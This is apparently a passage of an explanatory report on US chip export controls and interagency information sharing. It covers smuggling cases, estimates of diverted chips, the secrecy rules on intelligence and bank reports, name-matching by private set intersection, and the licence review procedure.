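# Information sharing among agencies in export control and compute oversight

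## Who holds the information that chip export controls depend on

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and it sets out the rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for a licence, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, known as the reviewing agencies, can each recommend approval or refusal. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign parties. Exporting specified items to a listed party requires a licence, which BIS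 usually refuses.

Advanced AI chips came under these rules in October 2022, and Commerce tightened the controls a year later. *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, says the controls aim to limit China's access to semiconductors that could help it build AI-powered military systems. There is some evidence of military demand. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, cites a June 2026 New York Times report that the Chinese army had sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, mount cyberattacks and design war games.

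The rules on which sales are legal have changed several times. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with them, but the US government restricted it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. The Commerce Department has since allowed some more powerful chips into China in return for a share of the revenue. To determine whether a shipment is legal, an official therefore needs the chip model, the date, the delivery address, the buyer's name and the location of the buyer's parent company.

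A company that cannot buy an advanced processor can rent time on one in another country without any controlled item crossing a border. Compute oversight, also called compute governance, is government monitoring of who owns and uses large amounts of AI computing power, and it is meant to cover this kind of use. BIS moved some way towards it in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

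### One consignment of servers

A shipment of AI servers might leave an American factory for a data centre in Malaysia and end up in China. This route is an illustration, but much of it follows what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment against three men, one of them a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Super Micro responded that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls.

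A Malaysian company might order several hundred servers through a distributor, with an end user named on the order. The manufacturer then has the best record anyone will have of the goods: models, serial numbers, price and delivery address. It knows much less about the customer, because it relies on what the distributor wrote down. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argue that the law gives companies little reason to ask more. Only a wilful violation is a crime. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

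BIS may not learn of a server order at all. If the servers need a licence, the exporter has to apply for one, and BIS screens the names in the application against its watch lists. But until November 19, 2026, BIS enforced no general licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, so a sale there to a buyer with no visible Chinese parent could go ahead without an application. A requirement now applies to those countries and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rule by the law firm Holland & Knight.

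When the servers leave the country, the exporter files an electronic declaration of the goods, their value and the consignee, which US Customs and Border Protection and the Census Bureau can see. CFO Dive reports that in the alleged Super Micro scheme, the servers typically went from assembly in the United States to the manufacturer's own facilities in Taiwan, and then to the company in Southeast Asia. On a route like that, the US declaration may cover only the first leg, and Taiwanese customs holds the paperwork for the second.

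The banks on both sides of a payment for servers can see which account the money came from, and that account may belong to a firm that appears nowhere in the order. An American bank that finds the payment odd files a confidential suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The bank does not see the shipment, however, and may not know that the money is for servers.

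At the destination, Malaysian customs records an import. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. The data-centre operator knows whether the machines are installed, how much power they draw and which customers use them. BIS can also make an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that a foreign buyer is real and uses the goods as declared. It makes some of these checks before it grants a licence and most after the goods have shipped.

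However, fake equipment can fool the people who inspect a site. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the defendants and others set out non-working replicas of servers in warehouses to make compliance staff believe the equipment was still in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China in unmarked boxes.

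Diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its declared user or country to a forbidden one, ends with the last leg of a shipment, and most of the evidence of that leg is in foreign hands. Chinese customs may log an arrival. An American intelligence agency may have intercepted the communications of the brokers arranging delivery and learned the real customer's name, which everyone else lacks. But originator control, which bars recipients from passing on intelligence or openly acting on it without the consent of the agency that produced it, can keep that name from the people who would use it. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and BIS special agents tend to come in late and work backwards from a tip.

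No one in government routinely sees this whole chain. Within BIS, the Office of Enforcement Analysis comes closest to bringing the information together. It uses public, intelligence and privileged government sources to advise on licences and support investigations, according to *Export Enforcement (EE)*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of the bureau's enforcement arm. But the office can only combine the information it receives. The brokers who arranged the route are the people most likely to know all of it.

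### Four kinds of failure

A consignment like this can get through because of several kinds of failure, which need different remedies. Sometimes agencies fail to share information. In other cases, nobody may have collected it, an agency may have passed it on in a form that nobody could use, or it may have reached the right desk without anyone acting on it.

Much of the relevant information is not in any government file. Grunewald and Fist found that US chip firms often do not know where their products end up, and that BIS has little spare capacity to find out. They counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and cited a report that the bureau had two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Better relations between agencies will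 not reveal who rents the processors in the Malaysian data centre unless someone is required to collect that information.

In other cases, an agency collected the information but did not pass it on. A bank's report about an odd payment may sit at the Treasury while a licensing officer at Commerce approves the next order. GAO found a similar problem within the licensing system. Material relevant to an application is scattered over several classified and unclassified systems, and BIS does not give the reviewing agencies ready access to all of it. Solving these problems requires giving agencies access to the information, along with legal permission to grant that access.

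Information can also arrive in a form that nobody can use. In a definition devised for another purpose, Grunewald and Fist call data about a smuggling case "detailed" if it would lead directly to enforcement, meaning that it includes the identities of the exporter and the people in the transaction, and the serial numbers of the devices. Suppose an intelligence agency tells Commerce that a data-centre company in Southeast Asia is sending servers to China, but removes the company's name to protect a source. Commerce has been warned but cannot stop a shipment. A tearline, a less classified summary that can be shared without revealing the source, is supposed to ease this problem, but it helps only if it keeps the details Commerce needs to act.

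Trade statistics have the same weakness. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reported in its collection *Geopolitics of AI* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a strong hint about the route, but these totals do not identify a consignee.

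The remaining possibility, that officials had what they needed and did nothing, is the hardest to establish from outside. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment made the allegations public. To an outsider, that interval would have looked like neglect. Commerce and the Justice Department say that their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2024, but Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026. That gap could reflect the slow gathering of evidence, a disagreement between departments or a failure to act, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

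Some losses result from unclear rules rather than missing information. According to FDD, when Commerce stopped enforcing a broad Biden-era chip rule in May 2025, it left unclear whether sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed a licence, and did not clarify this until May 31, 2026. In the meantime, exporters could have known exactly who was buying and still made the sale.

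### What BIS has to work with

How often officials fail to act on the information they receive depends partly on how many officials there are. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. But by GAO's count, 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that deals with foreign threats to communications technology supply chains, which is separate from export controls. The side of BIS that reviews licences grew from 217 positions to 218, and enforcement grew from 171 to 247.

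The bureau's funding has increased since. The House Appropriations Committee put it at $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. For 2027, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs the bureau, told Congress that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, with 25 officials overseas, and more cases and leads than it could handle. Agency heads asking for money tend to describe their staff as overstretched, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads for each agent.

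Some of the agents who enforce chip export controls may have been assigned to other work. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, relays a report in The Atlantic that Commerce moved some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's special agents, who number fewer than 200, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. Two former officials said that three or four served at a time. Commerce acknowledged temporary assignments, cited historically high levels of credible threats against the secretary, and said that it had increased the number of agents. It is unknown whether the assignments hurt any chip investigation.

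The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. In that fiscal year it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering everything BIS controls, from firearms to laboratory equipment. Only 54 of those checks took place before shipment, or about one for every 560 applications, though the two counts cover slightly different years. BIS therefore decides nearly every application without a visit, relying on information in the application file or in files held by others.

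BIS does act on the information it has. The same report counts 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and about $324 million in penalties, up from $16 million. A few large cases account for much of that increase, so it is weak evidence of how the bureau handles an ordinary lead.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, and all the published figures are estimates from models. They are usually given in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defines this unit as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100, so a chip faster than the H100 counts as more than one.

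Later estimates derive from one by Grunewald and Fist. They used press reports to estimate how many sellers operated in China's grey market and how many chips each sold in a year, then multiplied the two. Their median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

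Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so estimates of diversion and resale should agree. For diversion, Epoch AI added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and up for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000. For resale, it applied the CNAS method to newer data and got about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

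| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates in these rows are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS approach for half of its model, so an error in the original assumptions about sellers would affect all three. The diversion half of Epoch AI's model depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in its list of allegations. The Megaspeed entry is based on press reports about chips that seemed to be missing from its data centres, and Epoch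 AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

Individual shipments that outsiders can document are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

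None of the three estimates in the table covers chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely. For the physical trade, the largest unknown is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80, and relied on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because no figure for chips exists. If the share is near 80 percent, most of the smuggling has already led to an indictment or at least an investigation, and the problem lies mainly in what agencies do with their leads. If it is near 10 percent, investigators have never identified most of the smuggled chips as smuggled, and agencies have far less information to share than people debating the issue assume.

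## The secrecy rules, and lawful ways to share despite them

Agencies hold some of the names they would need to stop a shipment, but several rules limit what they can do with them. Separate rules cover BIS licence files, classified intelligence, the suspicious activity reports that banks file, and evidence before a grand jury (the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring federal charges). Governments that exchange intelligence also apply a third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing the material on without the supplier's consent.

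There are good reasons for all the secrecy rules, and some secrecy helps the government learn more. If Commerce blacklists a company a week after its director discussed a shipment on a particular phone, the director will change phones, and the agency that was listening will lose the source for every later shipment too. A smuggler who hears of an investigation can move the servers and destroy the records. Licence applications contain prices, customers and technical details that competitors would want, and exporters would write less in them if BIS published them. Banks would report less, or more vaguely, if their customers could read the reports.

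Prosecutors also worry that the defence can ask for what the government holds. In a Houston case over smuggled Nvidia chips, the judge at first required the Justice Department to produce non-public White House communications on China policy. He dropped the demand in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge accept a summary in place of classified evidence. If the judge decides the defence needs the original and the Attorney General refuses to release it, the court can dismiss the charges. An intelligence agency that gives a report to investigators takes on some of that risk.

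### Licence files

ECRA's confidentiality clause, section 1761(h), mainly keeps information from the public. The clause, which appears in the U.S. Code under *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers information that BIS obtains through licence applications, reporting duties, enforcement and other operations under the act. BIS must withhold this information even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records. The Commerce Secretary can waive the rule by determining that release is in the national interest.

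The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand the information, but the committee may publish confidential material only if its full membership decides that secrecy is against the national interest. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that BIS had approved licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers in under six months.

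Within the executive branch, the same clause creates a duty to share. Officials who help run the controls must give information relevant to enforcement to every agency with enforcement responsibilities. BIS can also share licensing information case by case with agencies that have no enforcement powers. The duty does not cover Census records, and tax returns can be shared only as tax law allows. The clause therefore does not explain GAO's finding that the reviewing agencies lack ready access to BIS's material. The duty's large exception is that officials need not share information where doing so would be inconsistent with protecting intelligence and law-enforcement sources and methods. That probably leaves much of the decision to whoever holds the source.

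Export declarations have a separate rule. Under federal regulations (eCFR), an official who discloses a confidential declaration without authority faces civil penalties. A declaration can be released if doing so is determined to be in the national interest, but whoever makes that determination must treat confidentiality as an important part of the national interest.

This secrecy mostly disadvantages people outside the government. A server maker has no general way to find out that BIS refused a rival's sale to the same buyer. BIS can choose to warn it with an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular item, customer or destination now requires a licence. Researchers who trace smuggling cannot compare shipments with licences. The law on arms exports protects licence applications in much the same way, as the eCFR's *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information* sets out, but it makes the countries,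 types and quantities of licensed arms public by default.

Section 1761(h) also does not expressly provide for giving licence information to allied governments. Section 4588, another national-security provision in the same title of the U.S. Code, expressly lets the responsible secretary share what an ally or partner needs for national security purposes, under confidentiality rules.

BIS's control over documents can limit what prosecutors share with a defendant. In the prosecution of Huawei, the Justice Department could not give the company full access to certain documents without a BIS licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Court Denies Huawei Bid to Access BIS-Restricted Discovery Material* (2024).

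### Intelligence and the originator's consent

Classification protects information whose release could damage national security. To read it, an official needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a work-related need to know the contents. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that sets the rules, lets an agency that receives a classified report pass it to another eligible agency without asking the agency that produced it, unless the producing agency has marked it as requiring consent. The usual marking for this originator control is ORCON. A milder version lets executive-branch agencies share a report among themselves but still restricts release beyond them.

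A licensing officer with the right clearance can read an ORCON report that names the true buyer of a consignment, but cannot ask the exporter about the name, put it in a refusal letter or give it to Malaysian customs. In addition, nobody may use the results of wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in a criminal case without the Attorney General's advance authorisation.

The incentives favour refusal. An agency that agrees to disclosure and loses a source bears the loss itself. If it refuses and the servers reach China, the failure is treated as Commerce's, and very few people will ever know that there was a warning. Refusal can still be right, since a source inside a procurement network might be worth more than stopping one consignment, but Commerce officials may not know enough about the source to challenge the refusal.

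Under the third-party rule, the foreign service that supplied the intelligence decides whether it can be shared further. If a foreign service tells the CIA which broker is moving chips, the CIA needs that service's permission before it tells a third country, and often before it tells Commerce. Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, and it requires US agencies to protect such information at least as well as the supplier does. The service can waive its rule for a single name or purpose. The rule delays sharing, and sometimes it prevents officials from explaining an investigation to the country where the chips are.

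### Bank reports and grand jury evidence

A suspicious activity report is secret mainly so that its subject does not learn of it. Neither the bank nor an official who learns of a report may tell anyone involved in the transaction that it exists, and a deliberate violation is a crime. FinCEN can give reports to law enforcement, bank supervisors and intelligence agencies, and officials may disclose them as far as their duties require. The bank cannot waive the secrecy. If a court orders it to hand over a report, it must refuse and notify FinCEN.

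A bank that has reported a server distributor therefore cannot tell the server maker, and BIS cannot cite the report in a public notice. However, the secrecy covers only the report and anything that would reveal its existence, not the underlying facts, so an investigator who reads the report can subpoena the account records and use those openly.

Grand jury secrecy protects witnesses from pressure and spares people whom the jury never charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets prosecutors share the material with officials who help them enforce criminal law, who can include a BIS special agent on the case. But the agent may not give it to the bureau for use in a licence decision or a civil penalty case. A court can authorise other uses, mainly in connection with a judicial proceeding, and in *United States v. Baggot* (1983) the Supreme Court held that a civil tax audit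 did not qualify. An administrative penalty case at BIS could face the same objection. The bureau may then have to collect the same records again under its own powers, or wait for the trial.

A wider exception covers national security. Prosecutors may give foreign intelligence or counterintelligence from a grand jury to national-security officials for use in their official duties, but must file a sealed notice with the court. Evidence that chips were going to the Chinese military would arguably qualify. The secrecy rules also don't cover everything connected to a grand jury. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled for a man seeking nine pages of notes from an FBI interview, even though agents had shown the witness grand jury exhibits during it. According to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Usher v. DOJ* (2025), the judge agreed that publishing the withheld passages would not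 tend to reveal anything secret about the grand jury.

### The YMTC records

A lawsuit over Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips, concerns how far BIS can keep its own reasoning secret. BIS added YMTC and its Japanese affiliate to the Entity List in December 2022, citing information that they might divert goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. A listing must rest on "specific and articulable facts". The End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that decides on listings, normally considers a written proposal that sets out those facts.

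ECRA exempts BIS from the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face, so a records request is one of the few ways a company can find out the facts. The law firm Husch Blackwell, acting for YMTC, asked BIS and the committee's other members for the proposals in September 2023. According to Husch Blackwell's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), Energy, State and Treasury forwarded their requests to BIS, and Defense had not replied when the firm sued a year later. In January 2024, BIS replied that it had found 553 pages and was withholding all of them under four FOIA exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, internal deliberations and personal privacy. It later released 10 pages in full and 124 in part, and then another seven.

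In October 2025 Judge John Bates found BIS's explanation for withholding Entity List documents inadequate, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). On classification, BIS had said that the material was top secret and that releasing it would cause grave damage to national security, but it had not explained why. The judge ruled that asserting the damage was not enough.

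The second dispute was about section 1761(h). BIS argued that the clause protects everything the committee obtains in changing the Entity List, and anything derived from it. Bates called this "too expansive a view". The clause lists protected material such as licence applications and evidence from investigations. He read these as examples, so other information qualifies only if it comes from a similar kind of activity. BIS had not described its memoranda in enough detail for him to decide whether they qualified. He also noted that ECRA calls for a transparent system, and that Congress had once declined a Commerce request to exempt "all information" submitted under an earlier law.

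Bates denied both sides' motions and declined to inspect the documents privately, which left the documents withheld and BIS free to justify that more fully. BIS could give the court some of its explanation in secret. In August 2025 another judge in Washington accepted the CIA's redactions in a case about Havana syndrome after the agency supplemented its public explanation with a classified one, according to the Justice Department's *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025). In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that an agency can claim the classification exemption despite missing some procedural steps, as Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures* (2025) explains. BIS may well keep most of the pages secret, but it will have to give reasons for withholding them.

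The case also suggests how secrecy can hurt enforcement. In a second suit, YMTC alleged that the proposals contained inaccurate information that came directly or indirectly from its competitors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Relied on Inaccurate Information From Competitor for Entity Listing, YMTC Says* (2025). The company says it found no violations in its own records, but it would have reason to say so even if the listing were sound, and nobody outside the government can check. Competitors know a great deal about each other but also gain from each other's listings, so a process that never shows the accused company the claim loses one way to catch false tips. Moloney (2025), in a comment for the Administrative Law Review, argues that the committee should give listed parties reasons based on facts. YMTC has since sued Commerce over the listing itself, according to Ma's *Chinese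 chipmaker YMTC challenges US Defense Dept in suit* (2025) in China Daily.

Courts have recently required more of the Pentagon, which keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that listing Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, had denied the company due process, but it left the designation in force (Clough, 2026, *Hesai Deprived Due Process Over DOD List, DC Circ. Says*). The same court partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026). Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* attributes that result to the lack of a publicly stated rationale. These decisions concern a different statute, and the Entity List may not have to meet the same standard, but they give Commerce a practical reason to collect evidence it can disclose.

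### Tearlines and parallel evidence

A tearline is named for the line on the page below which the writer puts the less classified version of a report. Suppose the full report describes an intercepted call in which the director of a named company arranged to move 400 servers from Johor to Shenzhen on a certain night. Below the line, the writer might state only that the company is probably sending AI servers to China. This version names the company but leaves out the call, the date and the number of servers, which Commerce doesn't need.

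A buyer's name can be the most sensitive detail in a report. If only four people knew that the company was involved, naming it would reveal to them that one of them talked or that someone was listening. The originator may therefore remove the name, or release it on condition that Commerce takes no visible action. Commerce can improve its chances by saying in advance what it needs, because a request for one buyer's name is easier to assess than a request for the whole report.

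Agencies sometimes share buyers' names even with private companies. Williams (2023), writing for the Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists, relays an account by Thomas Andukonis, a consultant who used to work at BIS. Andukonis said the FBI contacted one of his firm's clients, named a buyer in China who was seeking goods for Russia, and asked the client to report the next order. This is one consultant's recollection, but it shows that the rules permit such sharing when the holder of the information agrees.

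Agencies can also use secret intelligence to decide where to look, then act on evidence from unclassified sources. ECRA lets BIS demand books and records, issue subpoenas, and inspect goods before or after shipment. Company registers and commercial trade data, like the records that C4ADS searched, can supply more evidence. If these sources show the diversion on their own, the End-User Review Committee can cite them without disclosing the intelligence.

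Finding independent evidence takes time, and the open evidence may not exist. A subpoena has little force against a company in Shenzhen, and an inspector who goes to Johor may find replicas in place of the exported hardware. The practice can also be abused. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to reconstruct how their investigations began, to hide tips that came from intelligence intercepts. Critics call this parallel construction, and they object that a defendant cannot challenge a search whose real origin is hidden. Agencies can lawfully look for independent evidence, but that does not entitle them to give a court a false account of how the search began.

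### Matching names without exchanging lists

Tearlines and parallel evidence work only if someone already knows which agency to ask. Commerce may be reviewing an application from a company that an intelligence agency has been watching for a year, without either knowing of the other's interest. A hit/no-hit system reveals this overlap without showing the files. Each agency submits names and learns only whether the other has the same ones.

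The simplest design would compare hashes of company names, but it would protect the names poorly. A hash is a code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and the text cannot be calculated from the code. However, there are few enough company names to guess, so anyone with a copy of the Malaysian company register could hash every entry and see which codes matched.

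Private set intersection fixes this by having each side use a secret number. Suppose Commerce has applications involving Alder and Birch, and an intelligence agency is watching Birch and Cedar. Both use the same hash, which in this example turns Alder, Birch and Cedar into 2, 3 and 6. Commerce picks the secret exponent 3, the agency picks 7, and in every calculation they keep only the remainder after dividing by 47.

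| Company | Whose list | Hash | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Commerce | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Birch | Commerce | 3 | 27 | 21 |
| Birch | Intelligence agency | 3 | 25 | 21 |
| Cedar | Intelligence agency | 6 | 4 | 17 |

Commerce sends 8 and 27. The agency raises each to the seventh power and returns 12 and 21 in the same order. It also sends its own numbers, 25 and 4, which Commerce cubes to get 21 and 17. The number 21 appears in both results because raising a number to the third power and then the seventh gives the same answer as raising it to the seventh and then the third. Commerce knows that its second entry was Birch, so it learns that the agency is watching Birch. It also learns that the agency's list has two entries, but not that the other one is Cedar. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the exponents by trial and error. Real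 systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the exponents, and without the agency's exponent Commerce cannot test guesses against the codes it receives.

A serious weakness of the method here is that it matches only exact text. "Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp", "Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation" and "Changjiang Cunchu", the company's Chinese name in Latin letters, all produce unrelated codes. Both sides can agree on a standard spelling, submit several variants or match on company registration numbers. Looser matching catches more true cases but also flags innocent companies with similar names.

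Matching names against a list fails when a smuggler applies through a newly created shell company, because the company's name isn't on any list yet. Matching directors, addresses and telephone numbers would help if both agencies hold them.

A hit can reveal that the intelligence agency is interested in Birch, which may be classified, and a hit against a bank-report database reveals that a report exists. A dishonest or curious participant could enter thousands of names to see which ones matched. Agencies can limit this by capping queries, keeping logs and requiring a real case behind each name. They can also show the match only to the intelligence agency, which then learns that Birch has applied for a licence. That protects the source better, but it lets the agency with the most reason to stay silent decide whether to contact Commerce.

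The best practical precedent comes from the European Union's financial intelligence units, the national bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. Their network, FIU.net, includes a matching tool called Ma3tch. Each unit converts its names of interest into a filter of anonymised codes and shares the filter with the others, who compare it with their own data. From a match, a unit learns which country to ask, and it then sends an ordinary request for the file. EU law has provided for this kind of anonymous matching since a 2015 directive. Unlike in the exchange in the table, a unit that holds a Ma3tch filter could in principle test other names against it.

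In December 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor found that Europol, which then hosted the network, had no legal basis for processing much of the personal data involved. The European Commission took over the hosting in 2021. Officials still need legal authority to run a match, no matter how well the system hides the names.

No export control authority is publicly known to use private set intersection or a system like Ma3tch. BIS's watch-list screening cannot find a name that another agency has withheld.

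Within the US government, Commerce could more simply send its applicants' names to an intelligence agency to search for on its own classified system, because Section 1761(h) lets BIS share licensing information with other agencies. This needs no cryptography, but it does need a standing arrangement and someone to run the searches. Private set intersection is more useful where neither side can hand over its list, as between two governments, or between BIS and a cloud company with confidential customers. Either way, Commerce learns only that a name already on its list matched. To learn why the other agency is interested, Commerce still has to ask for the file, and the originator still has to agree.

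## How licence applications are shared between departments

Licence review is the most regular exchange of information in the export control system. BIS refers applications to Defense, Energy and State, except for the types of application a department has chosen not to review. The procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), and from BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications. Both give BIS 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

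### From filing to decision

The review period starts when BIS registers a complete application in its electronic system. Over the next nine days, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly and asks for anything missing. It must also consider how reliable each party to the sale is and review any available intelligence. If the sale needs no licence, BIS returns the application, and if no other department wants to see that type of case, BIS can decide it alone. Otherwise, it sends the file to all the departments at once, with its own analysis and recommendation.

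Defense is mainly concerned with national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State has a longer list, including missile technology, terrorism and crime control. Each department has ten days to tell BIS what the application lacks, so that BIS can ask the exporter for it. It has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A condition on a shipment of servers might forbid the buyer to resell them. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department makes no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

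When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. The Commerce Secretary appoints its chair, who considers the departments' recommendations and then decides alone. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are officials at about assistant secretary level, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, where the secretaries sit. Appeals must be in writing, and only the head of a department can take a case beyond the Advisory Committee.

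The time limits for a case that goes all the way up add to exactly 90 days:

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | A dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Members, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
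| Appeal | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Members, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | The head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The process can take much longer than this because some days do not count. The clock stops while the exporter answers questions, US officials check the foreign buyer before BIS issues a licence, or the US government seeks assurances from another government. The rules do not list an internal policy review as a reason for stopping it. But an exporter who has waited 200 days has little recourse under the order, which creates no right enforceable in court. BIS may treat some of the limits loosely. *Operating Committee (OC)*, a page on its website, says that the chair decides within 14 days "on average", whereas the regulation sets 14 days as the maximum.

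The 1995 order also gave the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff non-voting seats on the Operating Committee and both bodies above it. Neither has a fixed role before a dispute arises, although BIS can consult any agency. Even a minor disagreement between departments may therefore bring useful information into the review if an intelligence agency has been watching the buyer.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the exporter within five days of deciding. It gives specific reasons only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so it can use intelligence to support a refusal without disclosing that intelligence to the exporter. The exporter then has 20 days to respond.

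Since 2023, exporters planning to send certain advanced chips to China, or to another country under a US arms embargo, have been able to start with a shorter procedure, in which they notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether they need a licence. BIS had received 66 such notifications when GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* came out in December 2024.

### What the reviewers can see

In June 2025, GAO reported that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the information relevant to an application. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, had asked for the audit, which took 16 months. The auditors read the licensing procedures of BIS and Defense and interviewed officials in all four departments. They also asked BIS to respond to the reviewers' complaints and judged its practices against the federal standard that managers should give outside parties the information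 they need.

The auditors found that information about one application could be in four places:

| System | Classified | What it holds | Access for Defense, Energy and State |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUESS (Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System) | No | Applications as BIS processes them | Occasional, as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages |
| USXPORTS (U.S. Exports System), run by Defense | Yes | Applications that BIS refers, and the departments' recommendations | Yes |
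| BIS SharePoint site | Yes | BIS reports and other documents created since 2016 | On request, with approval |
| Email | Yes | Material that BIS sends out before interagency meetings | Yes |

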